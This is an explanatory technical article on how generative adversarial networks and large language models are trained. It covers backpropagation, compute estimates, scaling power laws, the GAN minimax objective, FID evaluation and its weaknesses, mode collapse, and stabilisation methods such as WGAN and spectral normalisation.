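# Generative adversarial networks and large language models: how they are trained and what their scaling says about capability growth

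## What are these two kinds of model, and what does it mean to train one?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) and a large language model (LLM) are both generative models, which are programs that learn a probability distribution from examples and draw new samples from it. GANs mostly produce images and sound, while LLMs produce text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes the learned distribution as an estimate of the unknown one that the training examples came from. Some generative models can give the estimated probability of a particular image or sentence, while others only produce samples.

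*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed the first GAN, which only produces samples. It consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a whole image in a single pass, and a different list gives a different image. The discriminator scores images as real or generated, and its scores are used to train the generator.

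An LLM works through a text piece by piece. Its unit is the token, a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model puts out a probability for each token that could come next. To write, the software picks a token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole passage:

p(the cat sat) = p(the) × p(cat | the) × p(sat | the cat)

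where the bar means "given". An LLM therefore yields an explicit probability for any text, which a GAN ordinarily does not do for an image. The drawback is speed. Goodfellow gives the example of WaveNet, a speech generator from DeepMind that also worked one entry at a time and needed two minutes of computation for one second of audio. He and his colleagues designed GANs partly to avoid that delay.

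### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes the network as layers of neurons, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A layer that connects 1,024 neurons to 4,096 others has about 4.2 million weights. Engineers choose the number and arrangement of the layers before training, and training sets the parameters.

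Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. It is usually an average of the errors over the training examples. For a network that predicts house prices, the loss could be the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. For an LLM, it is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose a little while the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

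new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

A model that predicts θ × x, where θ is its only parameter, is enough to show one training step. Suppose the training data holds one example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6, so the best θ is 3. Starting from θ = 1, the model predicts 2, and the loss, measured as squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising θ slightly lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new θ is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step raises θ to 2.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.07. A learning rate of 0.3 would have moved θ to 5.8 on the first step, well past 3, and raised the loss to 31.36. Each further step would have overshot by more.

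In the simplest version, which *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) describes, the engineer sets the learning rate by hand before training and keeps it constant. Real training runs use only part of the data at each step. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, the computer draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, updates the parameters and draws another batch. The gradient from a batch is only an estimate of the gradient over the full dataset, but it takes far less computation.

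Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Nudging each parameter separately and rerunning the network to see how the loss changes would take about a million runs for one step in a network with a million parameters. During the forward pass, the computer stores the intermediate results. It then works back from the loss towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus to find how sensitive the loss is to each layer's output and then to each weight. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to this reuse of quantities from the forward pass. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that a full gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function itself,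 however many parameters there are. In its timing test, on a thermodynamic formula with 50 variables, numerical differentiation took about 29 times as long as one evaluation, and the backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation. Backpropagation does need more memory, because it stores the intermediate results. Several researchers invented it independently before Rumelhart and colleagues made it popular in 1986.

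This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible parameters. Gradient descent provably reaches the lowest point when the loss is shaped like a bowl, but Petersen and Zech point out that a neural network's loss typically isn't, so the descent may stop in a shallow valley or stall on a saddle point. In practice it usually finds useful parameters, for reasons that are only partly understood.

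### Held-out data

A network can reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so researchers also measure its loss on held-out data, which is not used in training. The network generalises if this loss is close to the training loss, and has overfitted if it is much higher. The check matters more for modern networks than for older statistical models. Classical theory bounds the gap between the two losses by comparing the size of the model with the number of examples, but Petersen and Zech note that these bounds are uninformative when a network has more parameters than examples, as modern networks often do.

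Testing a model on held-out data assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and this limitation affects every claim about capability. A low loss on unseen web pages is good evidence of how well the model will predict other web pages, but weaker evidence of how well it will do a task that web pages seldom contain.

The check is different for a GAN because its generator gives no probability for a held-out image. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the nearest training image next to a selection of generated ones so that readers could see that the generator had not simply copied the training images.

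### Compute

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which Our World in Data (2025) defines as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

There are two usual ways to work out the compute of a training run, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that keeps databases on AI models, sets out both. One is to count operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many as the forward pass. That makes six, and hence a common rule for language models:

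training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

Here each token counts as an example. The first transformer, the network design that LLMs still use, had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens in training, including repeats. The rule gives roughly 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated the total layer by layer and got a lower figure, 7.0 × 10^18, mainly because some of the parameters are in look-up tables that need almost no arithmetic.

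The other way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. Multiplying that time by the chip's peak speed, and by 0.3 because chips in large runs spend much of their time waiting for data, gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. When a developer publishes neither the hardware nor the training time, Epoch AI assumes its estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of up to about 31, and it gives GPT-4 as an example.

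### How to read a power law

Many of the results on scale take the form of a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Suppose that a model's error falls as compute C to the power −0.1:

error = a × C^(−0.1)

where a is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.794, a cut of about 21 per cent. The next factor of ten cuts what remains by 21 per cent again, so that a hundredfold increase leaves 63 per cent of the original error. Halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute.

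A power law can therefore support both a hopeful and a gloomy reading. Each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by the same proportion, but it requires adding ten times as much as the one before, and the absolute drop in error gets smaller every time.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into log(error) = log(a) − 0.1 × log(C), which is a straight line with slope −0.1. Researchers therefore plot such results on log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A straight line on these axes suggests a power law, but only over the range of the data, and many other curves look straight over a short range. If part of the error is impossible to remove, the line flattens as the error approaches that minimum.

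### Three meanings of "scaling"

People use "scaling" to refer to three kinds of evidence. One is the controlled experiment, in which researchers train a series of models with the same recipe while varying the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, and compare the results. Since little else changes, they can attribute the differences to scale. The conclusion holds for that recipe and that range of sizes.

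A trend over calendar time compares models that different companies released in different years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. As of September 2026, the largest training run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 70 million times the compute used to train the first transformer. Models improved greatly over the same years, but their data and training methods also changed, so we cannot tell from the trend alone how much of the improvement came from compute. According to Epoch AI, compute predicts benchmark scores well within one family of models and less well across families, though the two remain correlated. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and it warns against using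 those entries to study how scores depend on compute.

A forecast extends a trend or a fitted curve to models that do not exist yet, so it needs assumptions about money, chips and time. To project how many models will pass given compute thresholds by 2030, Epoch AI varies its assumptions about spending on the largest run, the number of models per year, and how many of them come close to the largest. A steady trend can also depend on something that cannot continue forever. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips.

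With the exponent of −0.1 from the example above and fivefold growth a year, the error should fall by about 15 per cent annually. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result, because it assumes that the curve from the experiment holds at sizes nobody has tested and that the spending continues.

### Why compare the two

GANs and LLMs both consist of neural networks, and both learn by backpropagation and gradient steps. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of an LLM's training, every update is meant to lower the same loss. A GAN has two losses, one for each network, and each depends on both networks' parameters. Goodfellow concludes that GAN training is better described as a game than as an optimisation problem. Its solution is an equilibrium, a point at which neither network can lower its own loss by a small change in its own parameters. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues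 (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, add that the usual guarantee that gradient descent settles into a local minimum fails when several losses interact in this way.

Comparing the two kinds of model may help separate the effects of more compute on neural networks in general from its effects when training lowers a single loss. The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, because they also differ in their data and usually in their network design.

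The difference also affects measurement. A generator's loss depends on the current discriminator, so a lower loss can mean better images or a worse discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues had to score their GAN indirectly, by fitting a smooth distribution to its samples and calculating how probable the test images were under that distribution. On handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225 and the best rival 214 (higher is better). On faces, the GAN came second, with 2,057 to the best model's 2,110. They warned that the method was unreliable for high-dimensional data such as images, but used it because they knew of nothing better. LLM developers can instead use held-out text to measure the same loss that they trained the model to lower.

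## How does a GAN learn from a contest between two networks?

In the original GAN, the discriminator gives each image x a score D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x came from the training data. The generator turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). Each code comes from a simple fixed distribution, such as the uniform or the normal. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the software takes each one from a known source, either the dataset or the generator.

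Goodfellow and colleagues likened the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Police don't tell counterfeiters what gave a banknote away, but the generator's updates depend on this kind of feedback. Backpropagation through the discriminator gives the small change in each pixel that would raise an image's score. Goodfellow later suggested that the discriminator is more like a teacher in this respect.

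### The objective and the algorithm

A single quantity, V, governs the training of both networks:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over latent codes

V is never above 0, and it comes closer to 0 as the discriminator gets better at telling the two kinds of image apart. With natural logarithms, a discriminator that gives every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.2 has V = log 0.9 + log 0.8 ≈ −0.33. One that always puts out 0.5 has V = −log 4 ≈ −1.39. Updates to the discriminator raise V and updates to the generator lower it, so the procedure is a minimax game:

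min over G of [ max over D of V(D, G) ]

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of latent codes and run the generator on them.
2. Draw an equally large batch of real images.
3. Compute the gradient of V with respect to the discriminator's parameters and move them a short way up it, leaving the generator as it is.
4. Draw a new batch of codes, compute the gradient of V with respect to the generator's parameters and move them a short way down it, leaving the discriminator as it is.

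In principle, the discriminator should reach its best possible state before each generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues ruled this out because it would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would also lead to overfitting. Their algorithm allows several discriminator updates per round, but they used one, which required the least computation. By late 2016, Goodfellow preferred to update both networks simultaneously, with one step each.

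In step 4, the gradient runs back from the discriminator's output through its layers to the pixels, and then into the generator. The generator never receives a training image. It learns about the data only through the discriminator, which makes direct copying harder.

This route also requires outputs that can change by small amounts, which works for pixel brightness but not for words. Goodfellow listed this as an open problem for GANs that generate text, along with some possible workarounds. LLM pretraining avoids the problem because its loss depends on the model's output probabilities, which vary smoothly.

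### What the generator minimises

Let p_data(x) be the probability density of real images and p_g(x) that of generated ones. For a fixed generator, each possible image x contributes

p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_g(x) × log(1 − D(x))

to V. Suppose that the discriminator can take any value at each x, independently of its values elsewhere. Each contribution then has its own maximum. Its slope with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero when

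D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum. Where real images are twice as common as generated ones, D* is 2/3, and where the two are equally common, it is 1/2. Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives the ratio p_data/p_g. A well-trained discriminator can therefore be used to estimate how over- or under-represented an image is, even though neither density is known. Goodfellow regards this way of estimating a ratio as the main difference between GANs and other generative models.

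Putting D* back into V shows what the generator is up against. Let m(x) be the midpoint of the two densities, (p_data(x) + p_g(x))/2. The denominator of D* is 2m(x), so each of the two averages in V splits into −log 2 and a comparison with m:

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m)

Here KL(p ‖ m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Half the sum of these two terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), so

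V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

The JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. The lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator is therefore −log 4, and it reaches this only by reproducing the data distribution exactly. D* is then 1/2 for every image.

A world with only two possible images, A and B, makes the formula concrete:

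| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real images | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of generated images | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best discriminator output D* | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| Contribution to V | −0.866 | −0.419 |

The contributions add up to −1.285, which is 0.101 above −log 4. The JSD is half of that difference, about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms).

Since D* is higher for A, the generator can lower V by producing A more often. If the discriminator stayed frozen, the generator could keep lowering V until it produced only A, well past the correct share of 80 per cent. The best discriminator against that generator would give A a score of only 0.444 and B a score of 1, so the generator could then lower V by producing B more often. The discriminator therefore has to keep pace with the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained for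 too long against an outdated discriminator can lose most of its variety, a failure now known as mode collapse.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that p_g converges to p_data if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates change p_g directly. In practice, training updates the generator's parameters instead, and the discriminator is seldom optimal. Goodfellow concedes that the proof does not apply under these conditions, and in 2017 he knew of no theoretical argument for or against convergence in practice.

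GANs still produced sharp images when researchers trained them to minimise approximations of KL(p_data ‖ p_g), the divergence that maximum-likelihood training minimises, instead of the JSD. The JSD therefore explains less of the sharpness than many researchers, including Goodfellow, once thought. Goodfellow leaves the cause open.

### The non-saturating loss

At the start of training, the generator produces images close to noise, and the discriminator soon gives them scores near 0. A strong gradient would help the generator most at this stage, but log(1 − D) is almost flat there.

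The last operation in the discriminator turns an unbounded number s, called the logit, into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With respect to s, the slope of log(1 − D) is −D. At D = 0.01 the gradient therefore has a size of only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator should instead minimise

−log D(G(z))

averaged over latent codes. Its slope with respect to s is −(1 − D), which has a size of 0.99 when D is 0.01. Both losses push the logit in the same direction, but the new one pushes 99 times as hard. By the chain rule, the gradient that this image sends to the generator's parameters grows by the same factor. The two losses have equal slopes at D = 0.5. Near D = 1 the new loss flattens out, which does little harm because the discriminator already rates such images as real.

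This "non-saturating" loss has the same fixed point as the original, but the game is no longer zero-sum, and the result about the JSD no longer applies. Goodfellow says the only motivation for it was practical, to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing. Weakening the discriminator would also keep the gradient from vanishing, but he argues against it because the discriminator's estimate of p_data/p_g is correct only when the discriminator is optimal.

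### From latent code to image

The GAN objective doesn't specify the design of the networks. The first GANs mostly used layers in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes poor use of the structure of images. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position on a grid, so the network can use a pattern it learned in one corner everywhere else. Earlier attempts to scale up GANs with convolutional layers had failed. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) found design rules that made training stable in most of their settings. The resulting design is called DCGAN.

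A DCGAN generator starts from a latent code of 100 numbers. Its first layer turns them into a small grid with many channels, and four convolutional layers enlarge the grid into an image of 64 × 64 pixels. The discriminator does the reverse, reducing an image to one score. Most layers in both networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. Radford and colleagues found that deep generators did not begin to learn without it, but that applying it to every layer made the samples oscillate, so they left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first. They arrived at these rules by trial and error.

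Their experiments with a DCGAN trained on about three million photographs of bedrooms gave early evidence about what a generator learns. As they moved gradually from one random latent code to another, every image along the way looked like a plausible bedroom, and in one series a windowless room slowly gained a large window. Abrupt jumps would have suggested that the network had memorised individual photographs, so the smooth transitions make wholesale copying unlikely, though they can't rule out the copying of details.

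Arithmetic on the codes also worked for faces. Taking the code for a man with glasses, subtracting the code for a man without glasses, and adding the code for a woman without glasses produced an image of a woman with glasses. The results were stable only when each code was an average over three examples.

In another test, they marked 52 windows in generated images of bedrooms, identified 200 internal feature maps that responded to windows, and switched those maps off. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place.

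StyleGAN, which researchers at Nvidia introduced in December 2018, changed how the latent code, z, enters the generator. In a DCGAN, only the first layer receives the code directly. StyleGAN first passes z through a separate stack of layers, the mapping network, which turns it into another vector, w. The generator starts every image from the same grid of numbers. At each resolution, w sets the strength of the feature channels, and the generator adds random noise for fine detail.

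The codes z have to follow whatever distribution the engineers chose, even if some combinations of features hardly ever occur in the data. The mapping network turns these codes into vectors w, whose distribution can suit the data better, making it easier for separate directions to correspond to separate features. Because w enters at every stage, users can also mix two images by using one image's vector at the early stages, which control large-scale properties, and the other's at the later stages, which control fine detail.

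StyleGAN used the training method of Progressive GAN, a 2017 design that began with 4 × 4 pixel images and blended in new layers until it reached 1024 × 1024. StyleGAN2, from 2020, removed a blob-shaped flaw caused by the first version's normalisation. StyleGAN3, from 2021, stopped textures from sticking to fixed pixel positions when an object moved.

### Classes and captions

An ordinary GAN doesn't let the user choose what it generates. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this could be changed by feeding a condition c, such as the class "cat", to both networks, which then compute G(z, c) and D(x, c). The discriminator needs the condition because, without it, a convincing picture of a dog would score just as well as one of a cat when the user asked for a cat. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, published later in 2014, built on the same minimax objective.

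For text, another network first converts the caption into a vector, which serves as c. By 2016, GANs of this kind could generate images of birds and flowers from one-sentence descriptions.

Goodfellow reports that using labels in almost any form greatly improves how good the samples look, even when only the discriminator uses them. The reason is unclear. Labels may make training easier, or they may push the images towards properties that people notice without bringing the generated distribution closer to the data. He therefore advises against comparing models trained with labels to models trained without them.

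### Why the loss does not measure quality

A GAN gives no probability for a held-out photograph because a researcher would have to find every latent code that produces it, and the generator doesn't map images back to codes. Often no such code exists. A DCGAN generates a colour image of 12,288 numbers from only 100, so its possible outputs make up a tiny part of the space of images. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside that part, however good the generator is. Researchers can estimate a GAN's likelihood with extra effort, but Goodfellow points out that some models with good likelihoods produce bad images, and vice versa.

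The training loss is no substitute, because it also depends on the discriminator. In the two-image example, the same generator has a non-saturating loss of 0.69 against a discriminator that always outputs 0.5, and 0.87 against the best discriminator.

### Inception Score and FID

Researchers instead run the generated images through a separate network that plays no part in training. The usual choice is Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The Inception Score uses the classifier's output directly:

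Inception Score = exp( average over generated images of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

where p(y|x) is the set of class probabilities for image x, and p(y) is their average over all generated images. The score is high when the classifier assigns each image clearly to one class and the images together cover many classes. It ranges from 1 to 1,000. But the formula contains no real images, so a generator that produced one clear picture per class, over and over, could get the top score.

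Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to deal with this. They took the values of the classifier's last pooling layer, which gives 2,048 numbers per image, for the training images and for 50,000 generated ones. For each set they calculated the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. FID is the distance between two normal distributions with these means and covariances:

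FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) )

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 gets an FID of 1, and so does one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. FID combines two faults, unrealistic images and missing variety, in one number.

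To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces in six ways, including blur, noise and black rectangles. FID rose steadily with the damage for all six, while the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. FID became the standard measure. It agrees reasonably well with human judgements of realism but has several known faults.

FID depends on the number of images used to calculate it. Two sets of real photographs should have an FID of 0. But in *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared sets of real images from a standard dataset and got 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026), errors from finite samples can affect comparisons between models even at the sample sizes researchers use in practice. *MIND* (2026) notes that these are usually 10,000 or 50,000 images. Generating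 that many takes considerable time.

FID also misses any difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. Chen started from noise and adjusted 512 small images until their features matched the mean and covariance of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, which is better than the 58.6 for the same number of held-out photographs. This proves that a good score can be meaningless, but it doesn't prove that published scores are, because no ordinary generator produces such images by accident.

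FID's dependence on ImageNet matters more in everyday use. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, mapped which parts of generated portraits most influenced FID. ImageNet has no class for people, and the influential areas were mostly outside the face, on things like seat belts and bow ties. They then selected generated portraits so that the ImageNet classifier's top guesses came up as often as they did for real portraits. FID fell by 11 per cent, from 5.30 to 4.70. When they recalculated the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 0.7 per cent, so the portraits had probably not improved.

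A GAN can exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. Some discriminators start from networks already trained on ImageNet, and the generator then learns to reproduce the kinds of features that FID measures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a FastGAN trained this way that got about as good an FID as StyleGAN2, although human judges rated its images worse.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that the choice of resizing method or JPEG compression can shift FID, and that in extreme cases degrading the images improves the score. Researchers disagree about what the classifier's features leave out. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that training for recognition makes the features insensitive to texture and sharpness, which people readily notice. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers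 rely mainly on texture and neglect shape.

Differences in FID are most reliable between similar models, using the same dataset, number of images and processing code. Comparing different kinds of model is riskier. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues in which FID underrated diffusion models relative to human judgements of the same faces. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps.

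## Why does GAN training fail, and what makes it stable?

The convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't cover the small gradient steps that both networks take in practice. These steps can lead away from the equilibrium even in a game where each player controls a single number.

### Why gradient steps can go round in circles

Let one player control x and the other y. The x player lowers the product xy and the y player raises it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither can change the product by moving alone. The slope of xy is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y, so simultaneous steps of size 0.1 give

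new x = x − 0.1 × y

new y = y + 0.1 × x

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the mixed terms cancel:

(new x)² + (new y)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

From x = 1 and y = 0, the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and drift outwards. A step of size h multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + h², which is 1.01 here, so after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far away as when they started. A smaller learning rate slows the drift but can't reverse it. If the players take turns instead, with y responding to the new x, they keep circling but no longer drift outwards.

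Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a tiny GAN that behaves in the same way. In this "Dirac-GAN", every real example is the number 0, and every generated one is θ, the generator's only parameter. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope ψ, where a high value means "generated". The generator lowers, and the discriminator raises,

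L = −log(1 + e^(−ψθ)) + constant

Near θ = ψ = 0, this is approximately ψθ/2 plus a constant, which is the product game scaled by one half. Near this point, each simultaneous gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the squared distance from it by about 1.0025. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the distance keeps growing for any starting point and learning rate.

Suppose θ is positive. The discriminator tilts upwards to the right, which pushes the generator left, towards 0. The tilt keeps increasing while θ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the right answer, and the generator overshoots. The same then happens from the other side.

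Earlier work had shown that GAN training converges near the equilibrium if the real and generated distributions both spread through the whole space. But photographs probably fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values, and the ordinary loss does not penalize the discriminator for sloping in directions that lead off the sheet. The discriminator can therefore push generated images away from the data even when the generator is already perfect.

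A penalty on the slope removes the problem in the Dirac-GAN. The discriminator's objective becomes L − (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the product game with γ = 1, the second update turns into

new y = y + 0.1 × (x − y)

The squared distance to the equilibrium now falls by about 9 per cent a step on average, and the orbit becomes an inward spiral. From the same start as before, the players are at less than 1 per cent of their starting distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps. At γ = 2 they approach it without circling, and a larger γ slows them down.

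### Mode collapse

Suppose a GAN trains on handwritten digits and its generator draws 1s better than any other digit. It can lower its loss by drawing more of them. Soon most of its output is 1s, but only about a tenth of the real digits are, so the discriminator starts to score 1s as generated. The generator then switches to another digit, such as 7, until the discriminator learns to score those as generated too. Each batch may look convincing, but the generator never draws all ten digits at once.

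Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, attribute this to a discriminator that lags behind, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done.

The StackedMNIST test measures how much of the variety in the training data a generator misses. Each image combines three digits, one per colour channel, which makes 1,000 equally common combinations, and a classifier checks which of them the generator produces. According to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), DCGAN produced 99 of the 1,000 combinations and StyleGAN2 produced 940.

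Nobody can count the modes of ordinary photographs this way, and a generator may lose some of them and still get a good FID. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) therefore measure precision, the share of generated images that look realistic, separately from recall, the share of the real distribution that the generator covers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the GAN StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than the diffusion model EDM (1.86 against 1.96) and almost identical precision, but its recall was only 0.467, against 0.618 for EDM. Part of StyleGAN-XL's good FID may come from its discriminator, which uses a network trained on ImageNet.

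### When real and generated images don't overlap

Training can also stall when the discriminator is too good. A DCGAN's latent code is so short that its images, like real ones, lie on a thin sheet in a much larger space, and two such sheets almost never overlap by more than a negligible amount. Arjovsky and Bottou proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that a perfect discriminator then exists and that its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The closer the trained discriminator gets to this perfect one, the less the generator can learn under the original loss. The non-saturating loss restores the signal, but they found that it makes the updates very unstable.

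In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the real data lie on a vertical line at 0 and the generated data lie on a parallel line at θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum whenever the lines don't coincide, so it is the same at θ = 3 as at θ = 1 and gives the generator no signal that 1 is closer.

### Wasserstein GAN

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the probability moved times how far it travels. For the two lines it is simply |θ|, which falls steadily as the generator improves. Nobody can compute the best transport plan for photographs directly, but a theorem gives the same distance in another form:

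W = max over f of [ average f(x) over real images − average f(x) over generated images ]

The maximum is over 1-Lipschitz functions f, meaning f(a) and f(b) never differ by more than the distance between a and b. Without this limit, multiplying f by a large number could make the difference being maximized arbitrarily large.

In a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), the discriminator serves as f. Arjovsky and colleagues call it a critic because it outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. They updated it five times for each generator update and limited its slope by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each critic update. They called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", but kept it because it was simple and already worked well.

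The critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance W fell as the images improved, so researchers could use the training loss to track image quality. They can't use it to rank GANs with different critics, because its scale depends on the critic. A well-trained critic also still gives the generator a usable gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues concluded that researchers can train the critic to its optimum before each generator update, and that this rules out mode collapse.

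Five critic updates don't reach the optimum, though. Mescheder and colleagues showed that a WGAN with a fixed number of critic updates generally fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN. The optimal critic slope in that example jumps between −1 and 1 when the generator's parameter crosses 0, and a few small updates can't change the critic's slope that much.

### The WGAN gradient penalty

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushed most weights to the two ends of the allowed range and left the critic with very simple functions. In a 12-layer network, the gradient either exploded or vanished on its way back through the layers at every clipping threshold they tried. They replaced clipping with an extra term in the critic's loss:

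λ × average of ( ‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1 )²

Here ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the steepness of the critic's output at the image x̂, and λ is 10. Each x̂ is a random blend of a real and a generated image. The target steepness is 1 because the best critic has that steepness along the line between each real image and the generated image paired with it in the transport plan.

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" tested its gradient penalty by training 200 random variations of DCGAN on small ImageNet images. With an Inception Score of 5 as the threshold for success, 147 designs succeeded only with the WGAN penalty, 42 succeeded with both the penalty and the standard loss, and none succeeded only with the standard loss. No design passed a threshold of 9 with either method. Image quality was about the same for equivalent designs, so the penalty mainly increased the number of designs that could be trained.

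*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposed penalising only slopes steeper than 1, because the Lipschitz condition allows any slope up to 1. This made training less sensitive to the penalty weight λ.

### Spectral normalisation

A gradient penalty acts only at the images where the software happens to measure the slope. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, instead limited the discriminator's slope everywhere by rescaling its weights. For a layer with weight matrix W, they used

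W / σ(W)

where σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can stretch any input. The usual activation functions don't stretch anything, so the slope of the whole network is at most the product of these factors. Three layers with factors of 3, 2 and 1.5 could amplify a small change in the image up to 9 times. After normalisation each factor is 1, and so is the bound. The software estimates σ(W) by multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which adds little computation. The gradient penalty costs more because it needs an extra forward and backward pass.

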